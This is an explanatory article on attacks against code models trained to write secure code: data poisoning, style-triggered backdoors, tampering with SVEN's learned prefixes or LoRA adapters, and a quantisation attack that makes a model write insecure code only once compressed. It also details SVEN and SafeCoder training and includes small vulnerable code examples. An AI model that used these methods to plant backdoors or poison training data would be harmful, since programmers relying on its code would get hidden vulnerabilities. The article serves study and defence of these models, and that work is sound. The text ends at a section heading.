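# Data poisoning and prefix hijacking in code models trained for secure generation

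## What is a secure code model, and where can its training be attacked?

A code model is a large language model that writes programs. A programmer gives it the start of a program, or a description of what the program should do, and the model generates the code that follows. That code often contains security vulnerabilities, so since about 2023 researchers have given some code models extra training to reduce them. A model that has had this training is called a secure-tuned model, and the model it was trained from is called the base model.

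The extra training depends on files that many people can reach: example programs, the base model, and sometimes a small add-on that holds everything the model learned about security from that training. An attacker who changes those files may be able to undo or reverse the security training. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Prefix hijacking, a newer and looser term, means tampering with one kind of add-on.

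### How a code model writes a program

A code model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or part of a variable name. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, treat a program as a sequence of tokens that the model extends from left to right. The model computes, for every token it knows, the probability that this token comes next. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker or a length limit stops the process. The probability of a whole program is the product of the single steps:

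$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, on an enormous collection of public code and text. At each position the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next, and changes the weights so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

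$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the code the original programmer wrote, whether or not that code is secure.

Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. The most common kind is instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with suitable answers so that it learns to do what users ask. Instruction tuning does little for security by itself. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested four instruction-tuned models of that period and found that they wrote secure code only about 60% of the time.

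### Why code models write vulnerable code

Suppose a web application looks up a visitor's account by name. The program can build the database query by joining pieces of text:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The database receives a single string, in which nothing separates the programmer's text from the visitor's. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then some SQL, the language of database queries, can change what the query does and perhaps read other people's records. This flaw is SQL injection. It has the number CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of vulnerability types. The fix is to pass the name separately:

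```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Now the database treats what the visitor typed as a value, never as a command. Both lines give the same result for an ordinary name, so both pass a test that checks only whether the program works. A training example that consists of a vulnerable version and a fixed version of the same program is called a security pair.

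Public code contains plenty of both versions, and a model that learns to predict public code learns both. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured the problem in the Stack v2, a widely used pretraining collection with almost 600 million distinct file versions. They traced each version through the history of open-source projects to see whether anyone had later corrected it. About 17% had newer versions, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes. Even the cleaned and de-duplicated edition held files vulnerable to 6,947 publicly catalogued flaws. One cause is that when a project fixes its own file, the copies in other projects stay unchanged.

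Recent tests also show that models often write vulnerable code. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 48.4% of outputs from the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 62.4% from the worst, GPT-4o. Those models are no longer the newest, and such rates depend heavily on what the prompts ask for. For integer arithmetic, the rate was 87%. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found that all seven popular models it tested wrote vulnerable code, and that most of the flaws were of critical or high severity.

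The evidence is less clear on whether people would have done better. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites recent studies in which model-written code had more security problems than human-written code. In 2023, however, He and Vechev cited a user study in which programmers using a model did not introduce significantly more security bugs, since they could reject or correct its suggestions.

Most researchers who measure security count flaws with a static analyser, a tool such as CodeQL or Bandit that checks code for vulnerabilities without running it. The security rate is the share of valid generated programs in which the chosen checker finds no target vulnerability. SVEN and SafeCoder, the two training methods that matter most here, are designed to raise that rate.

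### Poisoning everywhere, or only on a trigger

Some poisoning affects every prompt of a certain kind. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Schuster and colleagues poisoned two code-completion models to recommend a weak form of encryption whenever a program used an encryption library. This made the attack effective but also fairly easy to notice, because anyone who tested either model on encryption would see the bad recommendation.

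A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, and that feature is the trigger. It can be a phrase in a comment or, in the attack that Tran and colleagues designed, the formatting style of the programmer's existing code. They state the attacker's aim as a sum of two probabilities, which in simplified notation is

$$\max\Big(\Pr[\text{vulnerable code} \mid \text{trigger}] + \Pr[\text{no vulnerable code} \mid \text{no trigger}]\Big)$$

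The left-hand probability corresponds to the attack success rate, the share of targeted prompts on which the model produces the vulnerable code the attacker wanted. The right-hand probability relates to how well the attack stays hidden, since a tester who never supplies the trigger sees a model that behaves normally and may even measure a good security rate.

In the experiments of *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the training sets for backdoors contain matched good and bad samples, while those for plain poisoning contain only bad ones. The good samples teach the model to write secure code when the trigger is absent. All of this work concerns ordinary code models, but the distinction carries over to secure-tuned ones. Plain poisoning should lower the measured security rate, but a backdoor may not.

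### What "white-box" means

In computer security, someone in a white-box setting has access to the inside of a system, while someone in a black-box setting can only use it from outside. The terms can be confusing because they may describe either a defender or an attacker. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) apply them to the defender's method. They class SVEN and SafeCoder as white-box because both need the model's weights, and PromSec, which repairs code by rewriting prompts, as black-box. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (2024) instead uses "white-box" for an attacker with at least partial access to the training dataset.

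SVEN and SafeCoder are white-box defences, and the relevant attacker can access the training data, the weights or the add-on modules. An attacker who can only send prompts to a finished model uses different methods.

The two senses are also connected in practice. A white-box method is useful only to someone who has the weights, either the developer of a private model or anyone who downloads an open one. With an open model, the base model, the security data and the add-on may well come from three separate parties, and the user must trust all three.

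### Where an attacker can get in

**Public code for pretraining.** This is the most open attack point, since anyone who publishes code may contribute to the next collection without being asked. Website owners can contribute too. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks them to hide links to poisoned data in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The data includes incorrect code with subtle logic errors, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. *Train in Vain* (2026) proposes that code owners alter their own published programs, without breaking them, to deter unauthorised training. Neither project aims to plant security vulnerabilities, but both show that people with no access to an AI company can try to influence what its models learn.

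Such people lack control over the training data. They cannot know whether a given file will survive filtering and de-duplication, and it will be one among hundreds of millions. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that the Stack v2 misidentifies where some of its files came from, so a defender who tried to exclude an untrusted author's code could miss the copies. The danger from this source to a secure-tuned model is an inference, because the poison would have to pass into the base model and then survive the security training.

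To poison **a published base model**, an attacker needs an account on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face and enough computing power to fine-tune an open model. Tran and colleagues assume such an attacker, who takes a respected open code model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result with a description that presents it as secure. Because the attacker has no access to victims' prompts, the trigger is a formatting style that many programmers' code already has. They found that 68% of the 100 leading Python projects on GitHub explicitly enforce a style on contributions. They also note that OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, lists this kind of threat among the top risks of adopting language models. The models they poisoned were ordinary code models that the imagined attacker only advertises as secure. Anyone who then applied real security training to such a model would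 be starting from one that already contained a backdoor.

The sets of security pairs are tiny next to a pretraining collection. For SVEN, He and Vechev selected 803 pairs by hand from existing datasets of vulnerability fixes, and SQL injection is the largest class. For SafeCoder, He and colleagues automatically searched more than 145 million public GitHub commits (recorded changes to a project). They kept those whose messages contained suitable keywords and whose changes removed a vulnerability according to CodeQL, which left 465 examples. Adding the SVEN data brought the total to 1,268, so one pair is about 0.08% of the set.

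Several kinds of people could plausibly tamper with this data. An outside contributor could get a misleading "fix" into a public project, although it would then have to pass a human reader in the SVEN procedure or an analyser in the SafeCoder procedure. The maintainers of the intermediate datasets could alter entries, as could anyone who gained control of the published copy of the finished file. An insider at the organisation training the model would have the easiest task. Neither paper reports any such tampering, and the risk follows from how the data was gathered.

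**The prefix or adapter file.** A prefix is a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the prompt inside the model. It steers the output without changing the model's weights. SVEN trains two together, a secure prefix for generating secure code and a vulnerable prefix for generating vulnerable code. Each adds about 0.1% to the model's size, and users can attach or detach it. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour. Like a prefix, it can be distributed as a separate file. The common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which He and colleagues used to train their largest SafeCoder models.

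The publisher of such a file can tamper with it, and so can anyone who takes over the publisher's account, uploads a convincing copy elsewhere, or has write access to the server or editor plugin that uses it. When He and Vechev introduced SVEN, they warned that a malicious user could insert the vulnerable prefix into an open model and redistribute the modified version, or run a hostile code-completion service with it. They had trained that prefix to test models, but an attacker could use it unchanged.

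People usually compress a large model before running it by storing each weight with fewer bits. This step, called quantisation, changes the weights slightly. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this change to make a model that looks sound at full precision but writes insecure code once quantised. The attack targeted GGUF, a family of formats with more than 70,000 shared models. The reported gap in insecure code generation between the full-precision and quantised versions is 88.7 percentage points.

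The attacker here is whoever uploads the original model. The person who compresses and re-uploads it is often an innocent volunteer. Compression triggers the attack, so a user who inspects only the full-precision version learns little about the compressed file on their machine.

Security training can even hide this attack. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), the attackers first trained a model with SafeCoder's objective reversed, so that it wrote more vulnerable code. They then calculated how far the weights could move without changing their compressed values, and applied SafeCoder normally within those limits. The full-precision model wrote secure code at a high rate, while some compressed versions wrote insecure code up to 97.2% of the time. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the attackers did the security training themselves. Still, the attack was tested directly on secure-tuned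 models, while the threats at the other attack points mostly were not.

### Where the two threats were named together

The pairing of data poisoning with prefix hijacking comes from a January 2026 audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec by Tessa and colleagues. The audit ends with seven principles for future work. In the first, they recommend that researchers state exactly which adversary a method is meant to withstand. They say white-box approaches should consider "training-time risks like data poisoning and prefix hijacking", while black-box methods should address threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

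The authors do not define prefix hijacking, and they tested neither it nor data poisoning. Their adversary can query a finished service but has no access to its parameters or architecture, so their measurements concern altered prompts. The recommendation identifies a gap, but they give no evidence of how serious it is. *Position*, by the same group later in 2026 (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), names data poisoning as the white-box risk and no longer mentions prefix hijacking.

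Prefix hijacking here means replacing, altering or maliciously training the learned prefix that controls a model's security behaviour. This is the natural reading because the audit lists the threat under white-box methods and gives SVEN as an example. Network engineers use the same phrase for the false announcement of a block of internet addresses, and in code completion "prefix" often means the code before the cursor. An attacker can swap a prefix file long after training, so the threat is not only a "training-time" risk. SafeCoder has no prefix, so the threat doesn't apply to it, although the audit's wording might suggest otherwise. The corresponding attack on a SafeCoder model would be to tamper with its adapter or weights.

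## How do SVEN and SafeCoder train a model to write secure code?

SVEN and SafeCoder both train a model on pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs, and focus the training on the small part of the code that differs between the two versions. SVEN trains a prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged. SafeCoder changes the weights during instruction tuning, which most models go through anyway.

### SVEN's prefix

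When a code model reads a token, it computes a block of numbers called a hidden state and keeps it for use with every later token. In the notation of He and Vechev, the hidden state at step $t$ is

$$h_t = \mathrm{LM}(x_t, h_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the current token and $h_{<t}$ stands for all the earlier hidden states. The model turns these states into probabilities for the next token. Normally nothing comes before the first token, so the initial hidden states are empty. SVEN puts learned vectors there, each with the same shape as a real hidden state. The model then processes them as if they came from text it had already read, although no text corresponds to them.

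There is one prefix for each value of a property $c$, which is either "secure" or "vulnerable". Attaching a prefix sets $c$, and the probability of a program becomes

$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)$$

The prefixes are short, with 8 vectors each for CodeGen-2.7B, an open code model with 2.7 billion weights that was the main test case in 2023. Prefixes for the other models tested have between 5 and 15 vectors. Because the base model stays frozen, training took less than three hours even for the largest model.

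He and Vechev found that simply placing the comment "The following code is secure" before the prompt gave no control over security. Fine-tuning the whole model with such comments also failed to control security, and it destroyed the model's ability to write working programs. One advantage of a prefix over a text prompt is that its vectors can take any value, while each word in a text prompt has a fixed vector.

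### How a prefix affects the output

The prefix acts through attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At the current position, a head computes a query vector $q$. Every earlier position $j$ supplies a key vector $k_j$, which determines how much weight the position gets, and a value vector $v_j$, which holds the information it contributes. With $d$ as the length of a key, the weight before normalisation is

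$$a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

A hidden state in SVEN consists of keys and values for each layer, so a prefix adds a few extra positions to this average. Let $A$ be the sum of the weights on the prefix and $B$ the sum of the weights on the prompt, including any code the model has already generated. Let $o_{\text{prefix}}$ and $o_{\text{prompt}}$ be the weighted averages of the values within each group. Splitting the sum into the two groups gives

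$$o = \lambda\, o_{\text{prefix}} + (1-\lambda)\, o_{\text{prompt}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Suppose the weights in one head sum to 3 for the prefix and 7 for the prompt. Then $\lambda = 3/(3+7) = 0.3$, and the prefix supplies 30% of the output. If some component of the output averages 2 over the prefix and −1 over the prompt, the head produces $0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.1$. Without the prefix, it would produce −1.

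The value of $\lambda$ depends on the attention query, so it varies by head, layer and position. A prefix can therefore have little effect on most of a program and a large effect where the model is about to build a database query. The prefix's share of the attention can also shrink as the text grows. If the prompt's weights summed to 27 instead of 7, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.1. The formula describes one head in one layer, but the prefix's effects accumulate across layers, because from the second layer on, the prompt's keys and values already reflect the prefix's effect in the layer below.

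### Marking the code that changed

One of the training examples in SVEN is a small Python function that fixes cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser. The vulnerable version puts a user's text into a web page as it stands:

```python
async def html_content(self):
    content = await self.content
    return markdown(content) if content else ''
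```

The fix replaces the second line with one that passes the text through a function that makes any script in it harmless:

```python
    content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

Only that line matters for security, so training equally on all three would mostly teach the model things unrelated to the flaw. SVEN therefore gives each program a mask, a list with one entry $m_t$ per token. The entry is 1 if the token belongs to the changed code and 0 otherwise.

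In the secure version, the mask covers only the characters that the programmer added, here the call to `markupsafe.escape` and its brackets. For vulnerable programs, SVEN marks the whole changed line. Marking only the removed characters would leave this vulnerable version with no marked tokens, since the fix removed nothing. He and Vechev compared this mixture with masks based only on characters, on lines or on whole programs, and the mixture worked best. Marking whole programs, which amounts to having no mask, worked worst.

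### SVEN's three losses

SVEN trains both prefixes in a single run by adding up three losses. The conditional language modelling loss is the ordinary training loss restricted to the marked tokens:

$$L_{\mathrm{LM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)$$

For the fixed version of the example, this makes the model more likely to write `markupsafe.escape` when the secure prefix is attached. For the vulnerable version, it makes the model more likely to write the unprotected line when the vulnerable prefix is attached.

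The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes on the same token. With $\neg c$ for the opposite property, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{CT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

Suppose the model gives the first token of the escape call a probability of 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the vulnerable one. The fraction is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the loss for that token is about 0.29. If training lowers the probability with the vulnerable prefix to 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.08. Training therefore makes the escape call more likely with the secure prefix and less likely with the vulnerable one.

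The contrastive loss would not be enough alone, because it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. If the probabilities were 0.01 and 0.0001, the contrastive loss would be close to zero even though the model hardly ever wrote the escape call. The language modelling loss for the same token would be 4.6, so training would push its probability up.

The third loss protects the model's general ability. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are the same. SVEN applies it to the unmarked tokens, comparing the model with and without the prefix:

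$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-m_t)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x \mid h_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(x \mid h_{<t})\big)$$

In the example, this keeps the model's predictions for the `return` line close to what they were before. The total is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} + w_{\mathrm{CT}} L_{\mathrm{CT}} + w_{\mathrm{KL}} L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The weights $w_{\mathrm{CT}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{KL}}$ set the balance between security and working code. For CodeGen-2.7B, He and Vechev chose $w_{\mathrm{CT}} = 4$ and $w_{\mathrm{KL}} = 1.6$. A larger contrastive weight made the programs work less often, and a larger KL weight restricted the prefix too much to improve security.

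### SVEN's data and results

The 803 pairs cover nine CWEs in Python and C/C++, all from a 2022 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. SQL injection accounts for 204 pairs and integer overflow, the smallest class, for 43. Nine-tenths of the programs went into training and the rest into validation.

The pairs came from three public datasets, CrossVul, Big-Vul and VUDENC, in which He and Vechev found many unsuitable entries. VUDENC was built by searching commit messages for keywords, so it included a change that only renamed a directory but was labeled as a path traversal fix. Other commits mixed a real fix with unrelated tidying, or used a function that exists in only one project. He and Vechev removed such cases by hand. A much larger set without this selection gave worse results.

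The SVEN paper measured security on 18 short programming tasks in which a model could easily write one of the nine flaws. It generated 25 programs for each task, discarded duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, and checked the rest with CodeQL. The secure prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%. The smaller and larger CodeGen models also exceeded 85% with the prefix.

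The rate of secure code varied widely between tasks. It reached 100% for SQL injection but only about 48% in one task on null pointers, where the base model had never written secure code. In a task on using memory after its release, the secure prefix lowered the rate by 11.3 percentage points. The improvement carried over only partly to flaws outside the training data. The rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four such CWEs and from 49.1% to 57.3% on another thirteen.

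The secure prefix slightly reduced CodeGen-2.7B's performance on ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems with tests, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. With 100 attempts per problem, the share fell from 41.6% to 41.0%.

The vulnerable prefix lowers the security rate and also leaves most of the model's ability intact.

### SafeCoder's two security losses

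SVEN was built for models that complete code. By 2024 many programmers were using models that follow instructions, and He and colleagues designed SafeCoder for these models. Each of its security examples has three parts: an instruction $i$, a secure program $o^{\mathrm{sec}}$ and a vulnerable program $o^{\mathrm{vul}}$. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The two programs are identical except that the secure one generates a 2048-bit key and the vulnerable one generates a 1024-bit key, which is too short to be safe.

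SafeCoder uses masks like those in SVEN. In the pairs that He and colleagues collected, the changed code makes up about 9% of the tokens. On the secure program, training minimises a masked likelihood loss, which raises the probability of the secure tokens:

$$L_{\mathrm{sec}} = -\sum_{t} m_t^{\mathrm{sec}} \log P(o_t^{\mathrm{sec}} \mid o_{<t}^{\mathrm{sec}}, i)$$

On the vulnerable program it minimises a masked unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of the vulnerable tokens:

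$$L_{\mathrm{vul}} = -\sum_{t} m_t^{\mathrm{vul}} \log\big(1 - P(o_t^{\mathrm{vul}} \mid o_{<t}^{\mathrm{vul}}, i)\big)$$

Suppose 1024 and 2048 are each a single token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 where the key length belongs. Both losses are then about 1.61. If training changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, each loss drops to about 0.11.

SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss serves the same purpose as SVEN's contrastive loss but needs only one model. SafeCoder never trains a vulnerable counterpart, so there is none to misuse. He and colleagues acknowledge, however, that someone could misapply the technique to train a model to write unsafe code.

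### Mixing in ordinary instructions

SafeCoder preserves general ability by training on ordinary requests alongside the security examples, rather than by using a KL loss. It combines the security examples with a standard instruction dataset and goes through them in random order. It applies $L_{\mathrm{sec}} + L_{\mathrm{vul}}$ to each security example and the usual loss to the whole answer of each ordinary example.

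The ordinary data consisted of 33,000 programming examples for models that specialise in code and 18,000 real conversations with commercial chatbots for general-purpose models. These datasets were 12 and 5 times as large as the security data, respectively, but the models still learned to write more secure code.

He et al. compared this design with SVEN's losses on the same data. Raising the KL weight in SVEN made the generated programs work more often but also made them less secure, while SafeCoder did well on both. They trained all of the model's weights in both cases, so the comparison tested the losses and not prefixes.

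Some kinds of flaw are much rarer than others in the security data. SafeCoder treats each combination of CWE and programming language as a class, and randomly duplicates examples from any class with fewer than $k$ until it has $k$ (20 for code models and 40 for general-purpose ones). This oversampling raised the security rate and made it vary less between training runs. It also gives examples from rare classes far more influence on training. The collected data contains only one C/C++ example of CWE-732, which concerns file permissions. If that example is in the training set, it appears 20 or 40 times in each pass.

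### How SafeCoder collects its pairs

Selecting pairs by hand is slow, so He and colleagues automated most of it. They first searched more than 145 million commits by keyword, using a separate list for each CWE. They also dropped commits that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, since a large change usually does more than fix a flaw. About 150,000 commits remained.

CodeQL then analyzed each project before and after the commit. A commit counted as a fix if CodeQL found vulnerabilities of a given type before it and none of that type after it. CodeQL could not analyze many of the projects, usually because a library they depended on was missing. It succeeded on about 25,000 and confirmed 1,211 fixes.

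For every confirmed fix, the pipeline took the functions that the commit had changed and labelled the old versions vulnerable and the new ones secure. GPT-4 wrote an instruction describing what both versions do, without mentioning security. He et al. then manually reduced the number of examples of two overrepresented CWEs, removed a few examples on which CodeQL was probably wrong, and added ten examples of null pointer errors. The final 465 examples cover 23 CWEs in six languages, and adding the SVEN data brings the total to 25 CWEs.

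### SafeCoder's results

He et al. tested six models, all from 2023, on 60 tasks, including the 18 test tasks from SVEN. They again used CodeQL for the evaluation.

| Model | Security rate before instruction tuning | After ordinary instruction tuning | With SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, ordinary tuning → SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% → 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% → 28.0% |
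| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% → 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% → 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% → 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% → 33.7% |

Every model reached a security rate of about 90%, and the largest drop on HumanEval was 2.7 percentage points. For StarCoder-1B, removing the unlikelihood loss reduced the security rate from 92.1% to 87.0%, and removing the masks reduced it to 79.9%. Training on the SVEN pairs alone gave 74.1%, mainly because those pairs cover fewer kinds of flaw.

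SafeCoder teaches a model about the types of flaws in its training data but little about others. On CWEs outside the training set, the share of generated code that was secure fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B and barely changed for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2. Only Mistral-7B improved clearly, from 57.7% to 67.4%. The protection and any errors in it therefore depend heavily on which pairs are in the training data.

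### Preference training in ProSec

SafeCoder must take place during instruction tuning, so developers with a finished model would have to repeat that stage. In *PROSEC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) addressed this with ProSec, a method that adds a security stage at the end of training. They also wanted more data than real commits could supply.

ProSec starts from ordinary programming requests. A general-purpose language model rewrites them so that a programmer would be likely to introduce a particular CWE. For instance, a request to find the first non-repeating character in a string becomes a request for a web page that does this and displays the user's input. The code model under training answers the new request several times, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers. The code model then tries to fix these answers using the analyser's findings, and ProSec keeps the fixes that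 pass the analyser.

The result is a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ (the fixed code) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the vulnerable code). The preference loss that Xu and colleagues used by default is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log P(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log P(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $|y|$ is the length of an answer, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. The loss is small when the model gives the fixed code a clearly higher probability per token than the vulnerable code.

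Training on these pairs alone could lead a model to add security checks everywhere, including places where they break the program. ProSec therefore adds pairs for the original, harmless requests that favor the ordinary answer over the security fix. When Xu and colleagues used only a tenth of these extra pairs in one experiment, the share of vulnerable code dropped to about 6%, but the model also became less useful, scoring about 15% on programming tests. With seven-tenths of the pairs, about 26% of the code was vulnerable and the model scored about 45%.

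On a benchmark of 694 requests, ProSec reduced the share of CodeLlama-7B-Inst's code that was vulnerable from 52.0% to 26.0%. Preference training on the SafeCoder data reduced it to 40.3%. For Phi3-mini-Inst, the share fell from 50.6% to 33.5% with ProSec and to 44.7% with the SafeCoder data. Xu and colleagues describe their models as 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than those trained on SafeCoder's data. These figures are relative reductions in vulnerable code, equal to about 11 to 14 percentage points. The ProSec dataset is seven times larger, but its size explains only part of the gain, since training on a random subset the size of SafeCoder's dataset still gave better security.

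### Synthetic pairs in Secure-Instruct

*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) also replaced real commits with generated code. For one version of the method, which kept SafeCoder's losses, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet descriptions of CWEs and asked for vulnerable programs. Of the 1,560 programs, 475 contained the intended flaw according to both CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube. The models then wrote fixes, and 856 pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs passed all the checks. For another version, the two models wrote 15,600 secure programs with no vulnerable counterparts, and Li and colleagues used these for ordinary instruction tuning.

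CodeLlama-7B's security rate on their own benchmark of 93 tasks rose from 47.6% before tuning to 60.6% with SafeCoder, 64.4% with the synthetic pairs and 69.8% with the larger secure-only set. When they cut the secure-only set to about the size of the paired one, the two sets performed almost equally well. The vulnerable halves of the pairs seem to have added little here, although they clearly helped in the SafeCoder experiments.

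Li and colleagues also used CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program to test whether it both works and is secure. The SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B met both conditions in 7.1% of cases, compared with 8.9% for the model before any tuning and 22.9% for Secure-Instruct. A model can therefore have a security rate of over 90% on one set of tasks and do poorly on another, especially when the tests require working code.

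### Prefixes for C code

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, used prefixes, as SVEN does, but trained them more simply, without a vulnerable prefix to contrast with the secure one. They took 37,540 vulnerable C files from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems, and repaired them automatically with hand-written rules. After they dropped the files that still had flaws, 33,975 remained. They trained prefixes of 10 vectors on these repaired files, paired with descriptions of the programming problems.

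Before training, StarCoder2-7B produced programs that compiled and passed CodeQL for 19 of 68 test prompts, which rose to 43 after training. CodeGen-16B went from 22 to 21. Part of StarCoder2-7B's gain came from more programs compiling, but the share of compiled programs without a detected flaw also rose, from 54% to 80%. Chae and colleagues did not test whether the programs did what the prompts asked, so it is unclear how much the prefixes reduced the programs' usefulness.

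### What each method has to trust

All five methods depend on a supply of code, a way to decide which code is secure, and the files that users load. The table lists these dependencies, which follow from the methods' designs, not from attacks on them. All five also depend on the base model.

| Method | Source of the security examples | What decides that code is secure | Other training inputs | Files that carry the security training |
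|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Three public datasets of vulnerability fixes | Manual inspection | None | Prefix |
| SafeCoder | GitHub commits and the SVEN data | CodeQL for the new pairs, manual inspection for the SVEN pairs | Ordinary instruction data, instructions written by GPT-4 | Changed weights or a LoRA adapter |
| ProSec | The code model under training | A static analyser | Ordinary requests, rewritten by another language model | Changed weights |
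| Secure-Instruct | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CodeQL and SonarQube together | CWE descriptions, ordinary programming data | Changed weights or a LoRA adapter |
| Chae and colleagues | C files from CodeNet | CodeQL, after automatic repair | Problem descriptions from CodeNet | Prefix, or similar vectors added to the input |

SVEN and SafeCoder both use losses that raise the probability of whichever half of a pair is labeled "secure". Neither procedure checks the labels again once training has started.

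SafeCoder's ordinary instruction data is a second, larger source of exposure to poisoning. CodeQL checks only the new security pairs, while the model trains on every token of the ordinary answers, some of which contain code. An attacker who couldn't get a false fix past CodeQL might therefore try poisoning the ordinary data instead, though He and colleagues did not test this.

ProSec uses almost no outside code, but it relies more on the model it is meant to improve, which writes both the vulnerable and the fixed programs. If that model contained a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the requests, the vulnerable code it writes when triggered would probably never enter the training data, and ProSec would have no example to use in correcting it.

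## How does poisoned code make an ordinary code model write vulnerabilities?

A code model trains on poisoned files with the same loss as on any other file. Training raises the probability of each next token, regardless of who wrote the file or why. If an insecure choice follows a certain kind of code in enough files, the model becomes more likely to generate that choice after similar code from a programmer. The experiments in this section all used models without security training.

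### How poisoning changes the next token

At each position the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

When the training file continues with token $c$, the loss at that position is $-\log p_c$. Its slope with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = c \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

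Training adjusts the weights to move the scores against this slope. The score of $c$ rises, and it rises more if the probability of $c$ was low. The scores of the other tokens fall in proportion to their probabilities.

Take the RSA example from SafeCoder, where the secure program generates a 2048-bit key and the vulnerable one a 1024-bit key. Suppose an unpoisoned model gives 2048 a probability of 80% and 1024 a probability of 5%. A poisoned file with 1024 in that position pushes the score of 1024 up with a strength of 0.95 and the score of 2048 down with a strength of 0.80. Suppose that many such files together raise the score of 1024 by 4 relative to all the others. Its odds against any other token then grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. These made-up figures show the effect:

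| Context | Next token | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key length in an RSA function | 2048 | 80% | 22% |
| | 1024 | 5% | 74% |
| | Any other | 15% | 4% |
| Start of a loop, after `for i in` | `range` | 70% | 69% |
| | Any other | 30% | 31% |

The loop hardly changes. The poisoned files probably contain loops too, but the model already predicts these ordinary loops well, so they have little effect on its weights. The model uses the same weights in every context, so the poisoning can still have some effect on other code, mostly code that resembles the target.

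The starting probability also matters. If 1024 had started at 0.01%, the same rise in its score would have brought it to only about 0.5%. The attack is therefore easier when it targets a mistake that programmers already make fairly often, because the model has learned to give that mistake some probability.

### Weak encryption for everyone, or for one project

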